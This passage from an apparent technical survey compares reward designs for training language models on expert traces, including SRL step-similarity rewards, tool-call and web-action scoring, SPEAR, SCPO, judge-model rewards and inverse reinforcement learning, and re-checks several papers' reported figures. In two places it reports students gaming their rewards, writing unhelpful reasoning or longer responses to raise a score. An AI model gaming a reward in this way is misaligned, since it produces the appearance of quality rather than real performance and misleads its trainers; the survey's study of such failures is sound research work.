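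On a hard problem it may never do so. If four rollouts contain "x = 5" and four contain "4 = x", the wrong step gets an advantage of 1 and the correct one gets −1, and no other rollout in the group offsets this.

The −1 for bad format is far below any similarity score, so a single failure greatly increases the standard deviation. In the example, the gap between the best and worst valid steps shrinks from 3.02 to 0.67, and most of the update trains the student to avoid the format error. This is useful early in training, but it weakens the feedback on content while the student still makes format errors.

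### How SRL credits individual steps

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In SRL each rollout contains only one step, so a shared advantage is enough for step-level credit. The second and third steps of a solution come from different prompts, so if the student handles the second well and the third badly, the updates can make the second more likely and the third less likely. A step's advantage also doesn't depend on what the student would have written next. In the step-level version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, however, a correct first step could become less likely because of errors later in the same response.

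Credit is less precise within a rollout. The student's private reasoning gets no reward of its own, but its tokens share the advantage of the step that follows. If flawed reasoning leads to a step whose text is close to the expert's, the update reinforces that reasoning too. A step that combines several operations gets a single score for all of them.

### Dropping groups with similar scores

Similarity scores are rarely exactly equal, so Deng and colleagues adapt dynamic sampling to discard a group when the standard deviation of its rewards is at or below a threshold.

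The threshold matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four rollouts score 0.80 and four score 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 1. Without a threshold, a 0.02 difference in score would therefore influence training as strongly as the difference between a step with no matching text and a perfect copy.

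### Results in mathematics

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1 and tested it on three mathematics competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and on Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions. For the competitions, they report the average accuracy over 32 random attempts per problem and the accuracy of one greedy attempt, in which the model always picks its most probable token. For Minerva Math, they report only the greedy accuracy.

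The baselines include SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, SFT on its shorter final solutions, and s1K-7B, a model that the creators of the dataset had trained on it. The RLVR baseline uses GRPO with dynamic sampling. In the table, "avg" is the average over 32 attempts:

| Training | AMC avg | AIME 2024 avg | AIME 2025 avg | AMC greedy | AIME 2024 greedy | AIME 2025 greedy | Minerva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
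| None | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| s1K-7B | 24.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20.2 | 11.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| SFT, final solutions | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 27.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| RLVR | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| SFT, final solutions, then RLVR | 37.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 35.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
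| SRL | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 36.4 | 26.9 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

SRL's seven scores average 26.9, but the paper reports their mean as 27.6. Every other row is consistent. Either the mean is wrong or SRL's AMC greedy score should be 55.0 instead of 50.0, which would give 27.6. The mean is more likely to be wrong, because the 50.0 appears in three tables, one of which marks 52.5 as the best AMC greedy score. With the corrected mean, SRL's lead over the untrained model falls from the reported 3.0 points to 2.3, which is also its lead over RLVR.

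These leads depend heavily on a few problems, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points of greedy accuracy and one AMC problem 2.5. In single attempts, SRL solved five AIME 2024 problems and RLVR solved three. SRL also led by four to three on AIME 2025, 20 to 19 on AMC, and 99 to 92 on Minerva Math. On the 32-attempt averages, RLVR did slightly better than SRL on two of the three benchmarks, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, and the untrained model did better than both on AIME 2025.

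Leaving out the greedy competition scores removes much of this noise, as well as the disputed AMC score. The right-hand column averages the three 32-attempt scores and Minerva Math. The table also includes two variants of SRL that Deng and colleagues tested:

| Training | Mean of all seven scores | Mean without greedy competition scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| RLVR | 24.5 | 26.1 |
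| Similarity reward on the whole solution | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| SRL without filtering | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| SRL | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3 | 27.6 |

SRL still beats RLVR, but by only about one point. Deng and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead another run would reproduce. They also used batches of 512 prompts for SRL and 128 for RLVR, because RLVR's filter removed most of the hard questions. They did not match the amount of computation the two methods used.

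The advantage over SFT is much larger, with SRL finishing about ten points above either SFT model, although all three learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same questions. The hyperparameters list three passes through the data for SFT, but the text gives a limit of 30 for every method, so it is unclear how thoroughly longer training was tested for the SFT baselines. However, the independently trained s1K-7B did even worse, which suggests that one poor choice of settings does not fully explain the drop. For a student model of this size trained on only 1,000 hard questions, the traces were much more useful as a source of rewards than as text to reproduce.

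### What filtering and smaller steps contribute

SRL without filtering had an average accuracy of 24.7, almost the same as the untrained model. Filtering out groups with nearly equal scores raised this to 26.9, or 27.6 by the printed mean. On this evidence, a trainer who uses the similarity reward without the filter may see no improvement.

The other variant tests the effect of step size by having the student write a whole solution at once, which SequenceMatcher compares with the expert's. This scored 25.9, compared with 24.5 for RLVR, so the similarity reward may help a little even without step-level credit. Dividing the solution into steps raised the score by another point. The 1.7-point advantage that Deng and colleagues report for smaller steps relies on the inconsistent mean.

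The whole-solution variant changes what the student sees as well as the size of the step. Its student sees only the problem, whereas SRL's student also sees the expert's earlier steps and needs to add just one. Some of the extra point could come from practising with partial solutions, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of more specific rewards.

### Partial solutions with a final-answer reward

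A trainer can also give the student partial expert solutions without comparing any text. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced R3, which does this with a final-answer reward. R3 uses a reverse curriculum, in which the student first starts near the end of an expert solution and its starting point gradually moves back to the beginning.

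In the counting problem, the student would first see three of the expert's four steps and only have to combine 33, 20 and 6. It would later start from two steps, then one, and finally from the problem alone, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the student has a 30% chance of getting each step right. It would solve the whole problem in 0.8% of attempts, but would succeed in 30% if given the first three steps. Giving it those steps would raise the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from 6% to 94%.

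Xi and colleagues used five or six starting points per solution. Training on them in order from last to first worked only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The student seemed to overfit to the short completions, and its accuracy dropped whenever the starting point moved back. R3 therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training. With Llama2-7B, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points and SFT by 5.4 across eight reasoning tasks.

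R3 rewards any route to the right answer, so a student isn't penalized for continuing differently from the expert. But it requires a checkable answer and a student that can sometimes finish the solution. The reward also applies to everything the student writes after the starting point, which is one step if it starts near the end of the solution and several if it starts near the beginning. SRL can reward a good early step even if the student could never complete the problem.

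### Following SRL with final-answer rewards

Training with SRL first and then RLVR gave the highest score in mathematics. SRL is meant to get the student solving some of the hard problems, so that it can learn from those successes during RLVR. RLVR should also correct some of the bias towards the expert's wording, because it gives "4 = x" and "x = 4" the same reward.

The RLVR stage raised the mean from 26.9 to 28.3. More than half of this gain came from solving three more AMC problems in single attempts. The 32-attempt averages rose by 0.6 points on AMC 2023, 0.1 on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on AIME 2025, while the Minerva Math score did not change.

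The choice of first stage made a much larger difference, with SRL preparing the student for reinforcement learning far better than SFT on the same final solutions. SFT followed by RLVR scored 17.4, well below the untrained model. RLVR recovered only about one of the eight points lost during SFT.

Deng and colleagues also found changes in how the trained models write. An ordinary model tends to reason in one block before the solution. Models trained with SRL, especially those that went on to RLVR, sometimes return to private reasoning partway through the solution. In one example, the model solves an inequality, opens a new block of reasoning to plan a check, and then substitutes its answer into the original problem. In others, it lists its steps in advance or reviews an answer before finishing. The distribution of response lengths barely differed between the untrained model and the SRL model,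 so longer answers do not explain the gain in accuracy.

### Results in software repair

For software, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on commands from 5,000 successful Claude 3.7 Sonnet trajectories. The trajectories came from SWE-smith, in which Yang and colleagues created bugs by breaking working code in 128 software projects. Claude fixed the bug in 36% of 17,906 attempts. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successes per bug, because repeated solutions to easy bugs had made trained models worse.

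The test was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose descriptions and tests people have checked. In the easier version, the student receives the files that need changing and writes a patch. In the harder version, it must also identify the files. The harder version uses Agentless Mini, a scaffold (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools) that Wei and colleagues developed. The table shows the share of issues each model resolved with greedy decoding:

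| Model | Given the right files | Has to find the files |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| SRL | 14.8% | 8.6% |

The SRL-trained model resolved 74 of the 500 issues in the easier version, compared with 42 for SWE-Gym-7B and 29 for the untrained model. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, unlike the differences of one or two problems in mathematics. Rewarding the student for predicting an agent's next command also made it better at a different task, writing the patches that both tests require.

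The comparison with SWE-Gym-7B is weaker evidence for SRL than it appears, because the two models were trained on different data from different experts. Deng and colleagues call it a direct and fair comparison between SFT and SRL because both models started from the same base model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained SWE-Gym-7B on only 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At an average of about 19 turns each, that is roughly 9,300 turns, compared with SRL's 134,000 training examples. Pan and colleagues also found that accuracy was still rising as they added trajectories, so SFT on ten times as many would probably have produced a stronger baseline.

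SWE-agent-LM-7B, which Yang and colleagues trained by SFT on their own trajectories, is closer in its data. It has the same base model and the same expert as the SRL student. The text of their paper gives the size of the training set as 5,016 trajectories, while the results table lists 2,000. All the scores below are for SWE-Bench Verified:

| | SWE-Gym-7B | SWE-agent-LM-7B | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
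| Training method | SFT | SFT | SRL |
| Expert | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Trajectories | 491 | 2,000 or 5,016 | 5,000 |
| Score in Agentless Mini | 4.2% | – | 8.6% |
| Score in the scaffold it trained with | 10.6% | 15.2% | – |

The scaffold has a large effect on the score, so SWE-agent-LM-7B's 15.2% does not show that SFT is better than SRL. SWE-Gym-7B resolved 10.6% of the issues in the scaffold it had trained with and 4.2% in Agentless Mini. The SRL student's training data came from yet another scaffold, so Agentless Mini was unfamiliar to it too. Isolating the effect of the reward would require running SFT on the same 5,000 trajectories and testing the result in the same scaffold. Deng and colleagues do not report that experiment, so the software results show that SRL improves the base model but not that it outperforms SFT.

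### What SRL requires of the student and the data

Deng and colleagues say that the student must already follow instructions well enough to produce relevant, correctly structured steps. If all eight rollouts break the format, each gets a reward of −1 and the filter discards the group, so a very weak student can get no update from SRL, just as it gets none from a final-answer reward. A short round of SFT could teach the format first, although SFT on the full solutions seriously hurt performance in the mathematics experiments.

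They add that the data must let the student earn good rewards at least some of the time. The expert's steps must also be correct, because a student that copies a wrong step still scores 1.

The reward also depends on the student being able to guess which step comes next. Putting the title of the expert's next step in the prompt removes much of that guesswork. All the rollouts then attempt the same operation, so differences in their scores probably depend more on how they carry it out. Deng and colleagues mention this benefit in a footnote but give no numbers. When the student solves a new problem, however, it has no titles or expert steps to work from, and SRL never trains it to recover from its own mistakes.

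## Scoring a step by what it means

Text matching can score a wrong step above a correct one. If the expert wrote "x = 4", for example, it scores "x = 5" above "4 = x". A scorer can avoid such errors by comparing only the parts that determine what a step does. Fixed rules are enough for some kinds of step, but others need a second model to judge whether two steps mean the same thing.

### Comparing tool calls field by field

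Tool calls are the easiest steps to compare by meaning, because each consists of a tool's name and a list of named arguments. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to call tools. Their reward compares each call with a reference call from the training data. If $p$ is the student's call and $g$ is the reference, the similarity is

$$\operatorname{sim}(p,g)=\frac{\sum_{k} s(p_k,g_k)}{|\operatorname{keys}(p)\cup\operatorname{keys}(g)|}$$

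The sum runs over the arguments that appear in both calls, and the denominator is the number of arguments that appear in either. For numbers and true-or-false values, $s$ is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. For text, $s$ is ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L compares whole words, so it scores "100" and "1000" as 0, while SequenceMatcher would score them 0.86.

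A response can contain several calls. The scorer pairs each one with the most similar unused reference call to the same tool, regardless of order. It then adds up the similarities and divides by the number of distinct calls, counting each pair once. An unnecessary call therefore lowers the score as much as a missing one. A malformed response scores −1. If the reference is a plain-text reply, the reward is the ROUGE-L score between the two replies.

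Ni and colleagues give two examples of calls that a right-or-wrong reward would reject:

| Reference call | Student's call | Right-or-wrong reward | STAR's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a site runs WordPress, giving its address and a browser name | The same, without the browser name | 0 | 0.5 |
| List the label brands for the format "A4" | The same, with "a4" | 0 | 1.0 |

The browser name in the first example is a default value, so the student's call works but loses half the reward. The published pseudocode would halve both of STAR's scores because it divides by the total number of calls in the two responses without subtracting the matched pairs. The formula and the examples agree, so a trainer who reimplements the reward should follow them rather than the pseudocode.

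To compare rewards, Ni and colleagues started from one 0.6-billion-parameter student, which had already learned to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter expert. They then ran reinforcement learning with four different rewards. ToolRL's reward is another hand-designed score for tool calls, and SWiRL's comes from a model that judges each call:

| Reward | BFCLv3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
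| No reinforcement learning | 49.56 | 39.00 |
| Right or wrong | 51.05 | 35.70 |
| ToolRL | 48.59 | 40.50 |
| SWiRL | 51.10 | 40.30 |
| STAR | 51.70 | 53.00 |

Nearly all of STAR's advantage is on ACEBench, which requires a call syntax that the training data does not use. The right-or-wrong reward lowered the student's score there. When Ni and colleagues varied two settings of the earlier distillation, STAR's final ACEBench score ranged from 47.8 to 53.0, and the table shows the best result. Even the lowest score is seven points above those of the other rewards, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks. The complete recipe, including distillation, helped the smallest student most, raising ACEBench scores by 25.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 9.3 at 1.7 billion and 2.3 at 4 billion.

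The judge behind SWiRL's reward can also approve a useless step. In one example, a user asks for an airport's code and number of runways, which the student has already looked up in the conversation, and the student looks them up again. SWiRL's reward scores this call 1.0 because it is a valid way to answer the question, while STAR's scores it 0 because the reference reply answers directly. STAR would also have rewarded the repeated lookup if the reference had contained one.

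STAR does not provide step-level credit, because a response gets one reward however many calls it contains.

### Comparing actions on a web page

Software for web agents usually numbers the elements on a page, so that the model can write "click 18". SequenceMatcher scores "click 18" and "click 19" at 0.88, although one might confirm a booking and the other cancel it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, handle this by checking the type of action first and then the parameters that determine its effect. These are their rules for three common actions:

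| Action | Score 1.0 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Everything matches | Right element, but a minor setting differs | Wrong element |
| Type text | Everything matches | Right box and similar text | Wrong box or dissimilar text |
| Open an address | Everything matches | Right site and path, but the query may differ | Wrong destination |

An invalid action or one of the wrong type scores 0. The scorer still uses text similarity, but only to compare the contents of matching fields. The rule for web addresses seems too lenient, because travel sites often put the date in the query (the part after the question mark), so a search for the wrong day could still score 0.7.

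Liu and colleagues trained vision-language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-5.1 as the expert. They looked for tasks with both a successful run and a failed or slower one, and found the last important point where the two diverged. This gave about 4,500 training prompts. In each one, the student sees the page from the successful run and is rewarded based on how its next action compares with the one that worked. As in SRL, each rollout covers a single step, so the method assigns credit to individual steps.

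When every rollout is wrong, partial scores can lead GRPO to reinforce a wrong action. Suppose seven of eight rollouts choose the wrong type of action and score 0, while the eighth clicks the wrong element and scores 0.3. GRPO would give the wrong click an advantage of 2.65. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a group only if at least one rollout scores 0.55 or more, which for a single action means 0.7 or 1.0. The standard deviation of the group's scores must also be at least 0.10. For some rejected groups, the trainer runs SFT on the expert's action without the expert's reasoning.

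Whether a group passes the second threshold can depend on which formula for the standard deviation the trainer uses. If seven rollouts score 0.7 and one scores 1.0, dividing by $n-1$ gives 0.106, which passes, but dividing by $n$ gives 0.099, and the trainer would reject the group. Liu and colleagues use $n-1$.

At 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 82.7% to 86.4% on WebVoyager, from 59.4% to 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web and from 55.4% to 57.7% on WebTailBench. Every version tested used the same reward, so the results do not show how much the field-by-field comparison contributed. Removing the SFT on rejected groups lowered the success rates by 1.7, 5.9 and 1.0 points, respectively. Also removing the 0.55 requirement made little difference overall, lowering the score on WebTailBench but raising it slightly on the other two.

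Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not credit a valid strategy that differs from the expert's. If the expert opens a shop's website directly and the student uses a search engine to find it, the student scores 0.

### Checking for the facts a solution needs

Written reasoning has no named fields, so scoring it first requires identifying which parts matter. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, do this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a drug and the disease it treats. They generate medical multiple-choice questions from paths through the graph, so each question comes with the chain of facts that leads to its answer, and the reward doesn't require an expert-written solution.

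The reward measures how many of the words that name the path's entities appear in the student's reasoning:

$$R_{\text{path}}=\min\big(1.2\,c+0.3\,h,\ 1.5\big)$$

Here $c$ is the share of those words that appear in the student's reasoning, and $h$ is 1 if at least two of them appear and 0 otherwise. If a path has three such words and two appear, the reward is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A separate penalty reduces the reward for repetitive text.

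The formula checks for the entities but not for the relationships between them. A student that says a drug causes a disease would earn as much as one that correctly says the drug treats it. The final-answer reward could penalize some of these errors, but Kansal and Jha give it a small range, 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A response that names every entity but picks the wrong option scores 0.5 before the repetition penalty, while a right answer whose reasoning names none of them scores 0.1.

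Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding similarity to expert reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured by the overlap between the two texts. This reward worked less well than the path reward, and they think it encouraged the student to imitate the expert's style. A third reward, for the length and apparent quality of the reasoning, was unstable, and the student learned to exploit it by writing reasoning that did not help.

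They ran these comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter model and used the results to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained only on questions whose paths contained one to three facts, but it outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest test questions, whose paths contained five. It also went through SFT on 19,660 questions before reinforcement learning on another 5,000, so the reward does not account for all of the improvement. The reward applies to the whole response rather than to individual steps.

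### Matching the order of an expert's reasoning

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, extract a list of milestones from an expert's reasoning and another from the student's, and compare the two lists in order. The kind of milestone depends on the subject. In mathematics, a pattern-matching rule picks out formulas and assignments such as "x = 5", but not bare numbers. In science, a small grammar parser picks out verbs with their objects, and for common-sense questions it mostly pairs nouns with their verbs. The reward is

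$$R_{\text{reason}}=\frac{2L}{|A_s|+|A_t|}$$

where $|A_s|$ and $|A_t|$ are the numbers of milestones in the student's and expert's lists, and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of milestones that appears in both in the same order. The milestones in the sequence don't have to be adjacent.

In one of the paper's examples, a chemistry question involves three reactions:

| Expert's milestone | Student's milestone | Match |
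|---|---|---|
| add methyl group | add methyl group | Yes |
| oxidize alcohol | oxidize alcohol | Yes |
| add carbon unit | remove methylene unit | No |

Two of the three match, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. The student's final answer is correct, so a final-answer reward would not penalize the error in the third step.

Milestones must match exactly. If the expert writes "x = 4", a student that writes "x = 5" gets nothing for that milestone, whereas SequenceMatcher would give it 0.8. But a student that writes "4 = x" also gets nothing. In the chemistry example, "add methylene unit" would have been correct but would not have matched "add carbon unit".

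The reward also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose each of the four steps in the counting problem gives one milestone, and the student counts the multiples of 5 before the multiples of 3. The solution is just as good, but the longest shared sequence has three milestones instead of four, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.75. Li and colleagues say that valid reasoning in a different order can receive a lower reward, especially on open-ended tasks.

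SPEAR adds half of this reward to a final-answer reward of 1 or 0, and gives zero to any response in the wrong format. Among correctly formatted responses, a wrong answer earns at most 0.5 and a correct one at least 1, so SPEAR's reward, unlike Kansal and Jha's, never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. It can still give different scores to the rollouts in a group when all their answers are wrong.

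With Qwen3-4B as the student and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert, adding the milestone reward to GRPO raised accuracy from 71.4% to 73.8% on MATH and from 37.4% to 40.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The improvements on grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions were 1.8 and 1.4 points. Li and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on Llama-3-8B:

| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
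|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.80 | 25.75 |
| Final answer only | 28.40 | 29.80 |
| Final answer and shared words in order | 28.40 | 29.29 |
| Final answer and milestones in any order | 28.20 | 29.80 |
| Final answer and milestones in order (SPEAR) | 30.60 | 31.82 |
| Milestones in order, without the final answer | 25.40 | 26.77 |

Rewarding the model for matching the expert's words, or for matching milestones in any order, did no better than the final-answer reward alone; only rewarding milestones matched in order helped. However, SPEAR's advantage was only 11 of the 500 MATH questions and four of the 198 GPQA questions. Li and colleagues describe their scores as averages over three runs, but every MATH score in this table is a whole number of questions out of 500. That would be very unlikely for averages, so the scores may come from single runs.

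Without the final-answer reward (last row), the student did worse on MATH than before training, so resembling the expert is not enough in this setting. SRL improved its student without any final-answer reward, but it scored one step at a time and showed the student the expert's earlier steps. SPEAR gives one reward for the whole response, so it does not credit individual steps.

### Rewarding only new progress

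A student might also collect reward by repeating a good step. SPEAR discourages this because each extra milestone lengthens the student's list and lowers its score. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with repetition more directly. Its method, SCPO, compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a successful one and credits each successful step at most once.

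SCPO does not use an expert. Its reference is the longest successful rollout in the group, which the student wrote itself. A small model that Xu and colleagues did not train further reads a failed step and a reference step together and gives their similarity, $M$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $M$ exceeds a threshold, the failed step can earn

$$r=\frac{\max(0,\,M-\lambda)}{1-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the similarity at which credit begins. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 would earn 0.8. The matched position must also lie beyond every position in the reference that has already earned credit.

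Suppose the task is to heat an apple and put it on the table. In the successful rollout, the student goes to the fridge, takes the apple, heats it and puts it on the table. If SCPO went through a failed attempt in order, it would assign credit as follows:

| Step in the failed attempt | Matching reference step | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the fridge | First | Yes |
| Take the apple | Second | Yes |
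| Go back to the fridge | First | No, because that position is behind the student's progress |
| Heat the apple | Third | Yes |
| Put the apple on the shelf | None | No |

In practice, Xu and colleagues have SCPO process the steps out of order so that the routine moves that begin many attempts do not use up the available positions. But if SCPO considers the heating step first, the two earlier reference positions close, and the correct steps that match them earn nothing. Even so, this version completed 93.7% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 90.4% for the in-order version.

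SCPO assigns each reward to the step that earned it. It builds on GiGPO, which compares the steps that different rollouts took from the same state. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, SCPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld from GiGPO's 86.7% to 93.7%, and on WebShop, an online shopping task, from 65.0% to 74.8%. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were 4.5 and 4.7 points. Xu and colleagues used GiGPO's published settings but took its scores from the GiGPO paper, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of the improvement.

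Allowing a reference step to earn credit repeatedly lowered the average success rate on ALFWorld from 93.7% to 90.1%. This difference alone is weak evidence, because the SCPO results had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three training runs. The results by task type are more informative. Success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% on two-object tasks but rose to 100% on the simplest tasks. Repeating a familiar step probably does more harm when a task needs a long sequence of different steps.

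SCPO has two limitations on the hard problems that motivate step rewards. It needs at least one success in each group, so it does nothing when all eight rollouts fail. A trainer could perhaps use an expert trace as the reference in that case, but Xu and colleagues did not test this and suggest saving the student's past successes instead. SCPO also brought no clear improvement in early experiments on mathematics and code. Xu and colleagues think this is because the similarity model could not reliably distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly wrong one.

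### Asking a model whether two patches do the same thing

For code, a much larger model can act as the judge. Wei and colleagues had rewarded bug fixes for resembling the developers' own patch. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, kept the comparison with a human patch but replaced most of the text matching with a question to Kimi-Dev-72B, a 72-billion-parameter coding model. They ask whether the student's patch is equivalent in meaning to the human one, and use the probability that the model assigns to "YES" as the reward:

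| Student's patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has the same text as the human patch | 1 |
| Leaves the code unchanged | 0 |
| Cannot be parsed | −1 |
| Anything else | The judge's probability of "YES" |

The probability is more informative than the one-word answer because the judge can give 0.6 to one doubtful patch and 0.3 to another. As in Wei and colleagues' work, the aim was to avoid running each project's tests.

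They compared the judge with text matching on a 14-billion-parameter student. Because they suspected that low similarity scores were mostly noise, they also tried setting every score below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the share of issues in SWE-bench Verified that each model resolved, averaged over four attempts:

| Reward | Given the right files | Given four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
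| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, scores under 0.5 set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge, scores under 0.5 set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge works better and that text similarity below 0.5 gives unreliable guidance. The results are consistent with this, but the differences are small. Using the judge instead of plain text matching added 0.4 points in one test and 1.1 in the other, or about two and six of the 500 issues. Removing low text scores added 0.2 and 0.4 points. Training with any of these rewards produced most of the improvement, so text matching may be good enough when a 72-billion-parameter judge is too expensive.

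Wang and colleagues trained their final models using the judge without the cutoff. This stage raised the share of issues resolved from 33.3% to 38.5% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.6% to 37.2% for the other. They did not repeat the comparison with text matching at that size. The reward covers a whole patch, so it does not provide step-level credit either.

A trainer could have a judge model compare each step of a solution with a checklist of the expert's steps. The judge could then treat "4 = x" and "x = 4" as the same result, and accept steps in a different order. It would still need instructions for handling other valid methods, since a good step may not match anything on the checklist. The trainer could give full reward whenever the facts and the result are right, and use the checklist only for partial credit.

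A student can also learn to exploit any judge, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues saw this in a different part of their work, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter student with reward models, which predict which response people would prefer. The student raised its reward by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths were much more stable, and the student scored about three points higher on AIME 2025. Those reward models scored general quality and had no reference solution, so a judge that compares steps with an expert's may be harder to exploit. A trainer should still check whether a rising reward comes with better results on problems that a program can grade.

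## Learning a reward model from expert traces

A reward model can learn what makes a step match the expert's from examples of expert and student reasoning, whereas field-by-field rules and judge models need someone to decide this in advance. Once trained, some reward models can score solutions to problems that no expert has solved.

### Inferring what the expert optimizes

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The student then trains on that reward. A common form of the objective is

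$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi_E$ is the expert and $\pi$ is the student. The maximization searches for a reward that scores the expert's responses as far above the student's as possible. The minimization trains the student to close that gap. $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the student's responses are, and including it keeps the student from always giving the same response to a problem. $\psi(r)$ is a penalty that rules out extreme rewards.

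Suppose the student always counts the 6 shared multiples twice in the counting problem and answers 53. A reward for subtracting those 6 distinguishes the expert's traces from the student's. Once the student learns to subtract them, that reward no longer distinguishes the two, and the reward model has to learn another difference. In practice, trainers alternate small updates to the reward model and the student.

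Many rewards can explain the same traces. For example, a reward for phrases the expert often uses might separate expert traces from student traces as well as a reward for correct arithmetic does. Which reward the model learns depends largely on the examples it has to tell apart.

Learning a reward takes more work than copying the expert, but *rePIRL* (2026) argues that the reward is worth learning because a trainer can later combine it with other rewards. The method learns a process reward model from expert traces alone, whereas many such models need human labels for the steps or a compute-heavy search to estimate each step's value. It also doesn't need the expert's token probabilities, so the expert can be a human.

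### How R-AIRL scores reasoning

Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), first published in October 2025 and later revised, applies IRL to written reasoning. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The student writes several solutions to each problem.
2. R-AIRL sorts the traces by their final answers. Traces that agree with the expert's answer are positive examples, and traces that disagree are negative ones.
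3. It adds corrupted expert traces to the negative examples. The corruptions flip the sign of an operation, change a number slightly, or swap the final answer with an earlier result.
4. A classifier learns to tell positive traces from negative ones.
5. The classifier scores the student's solutions, and GRPO updates the student.

The classifier is a language model whose output layer gives one number per token instead of a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If $D_t$ is the probability it gives that a trace is positive, judging from the problem and the text up to token $t$, the reward for that token is the log-odds:

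$$r_t=\log\frac{D_t}{1-D_t}$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives −2.2.

Every token takes the label of its whole trace, so the labels don't mark where a trace goes wrong. The corrupted copies help the classifier find the error. For example, suppose the expert's solution and its corrupted copy both begin with 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but the copy then adds the 6 multiples of both instead of subtracting them. The opening appears in both the positive and negative sets, so it barely helps the classifier distinguish them, and its reward stays near 0. The reward drops at the wrong sign because that error appears only in the negative set.

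Corrupted copies also make it harder for the classifier to rely on style, since they match the expert's style but contain an error. In the first version of R-AIRL, a Llama-3.1-8B student solved 49% of GSM8K problems in one attempt when trained with corrupted traces and 31% without them.

That version trained the classifier only to separate expert traces from student traces, so a correct solution by the student counted as a negative example. Sorting traces by their final answer avoids this, but it makes training depend on final answers again. The classifier partly learns what solutions with the right answer look like, and training requires a way to check whether two answers agree. A trace that reaches the right answer through invalid steps also counts as positive.

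R-AIRL can still produce an update when all the student's answers are wrong, because the classifier gives different scores to different wrong solutions. But R-AIRL averages the token rewards into one number per response, so even its dense scoring does not provide step-level credit.

### What R-AIRL's reward improves

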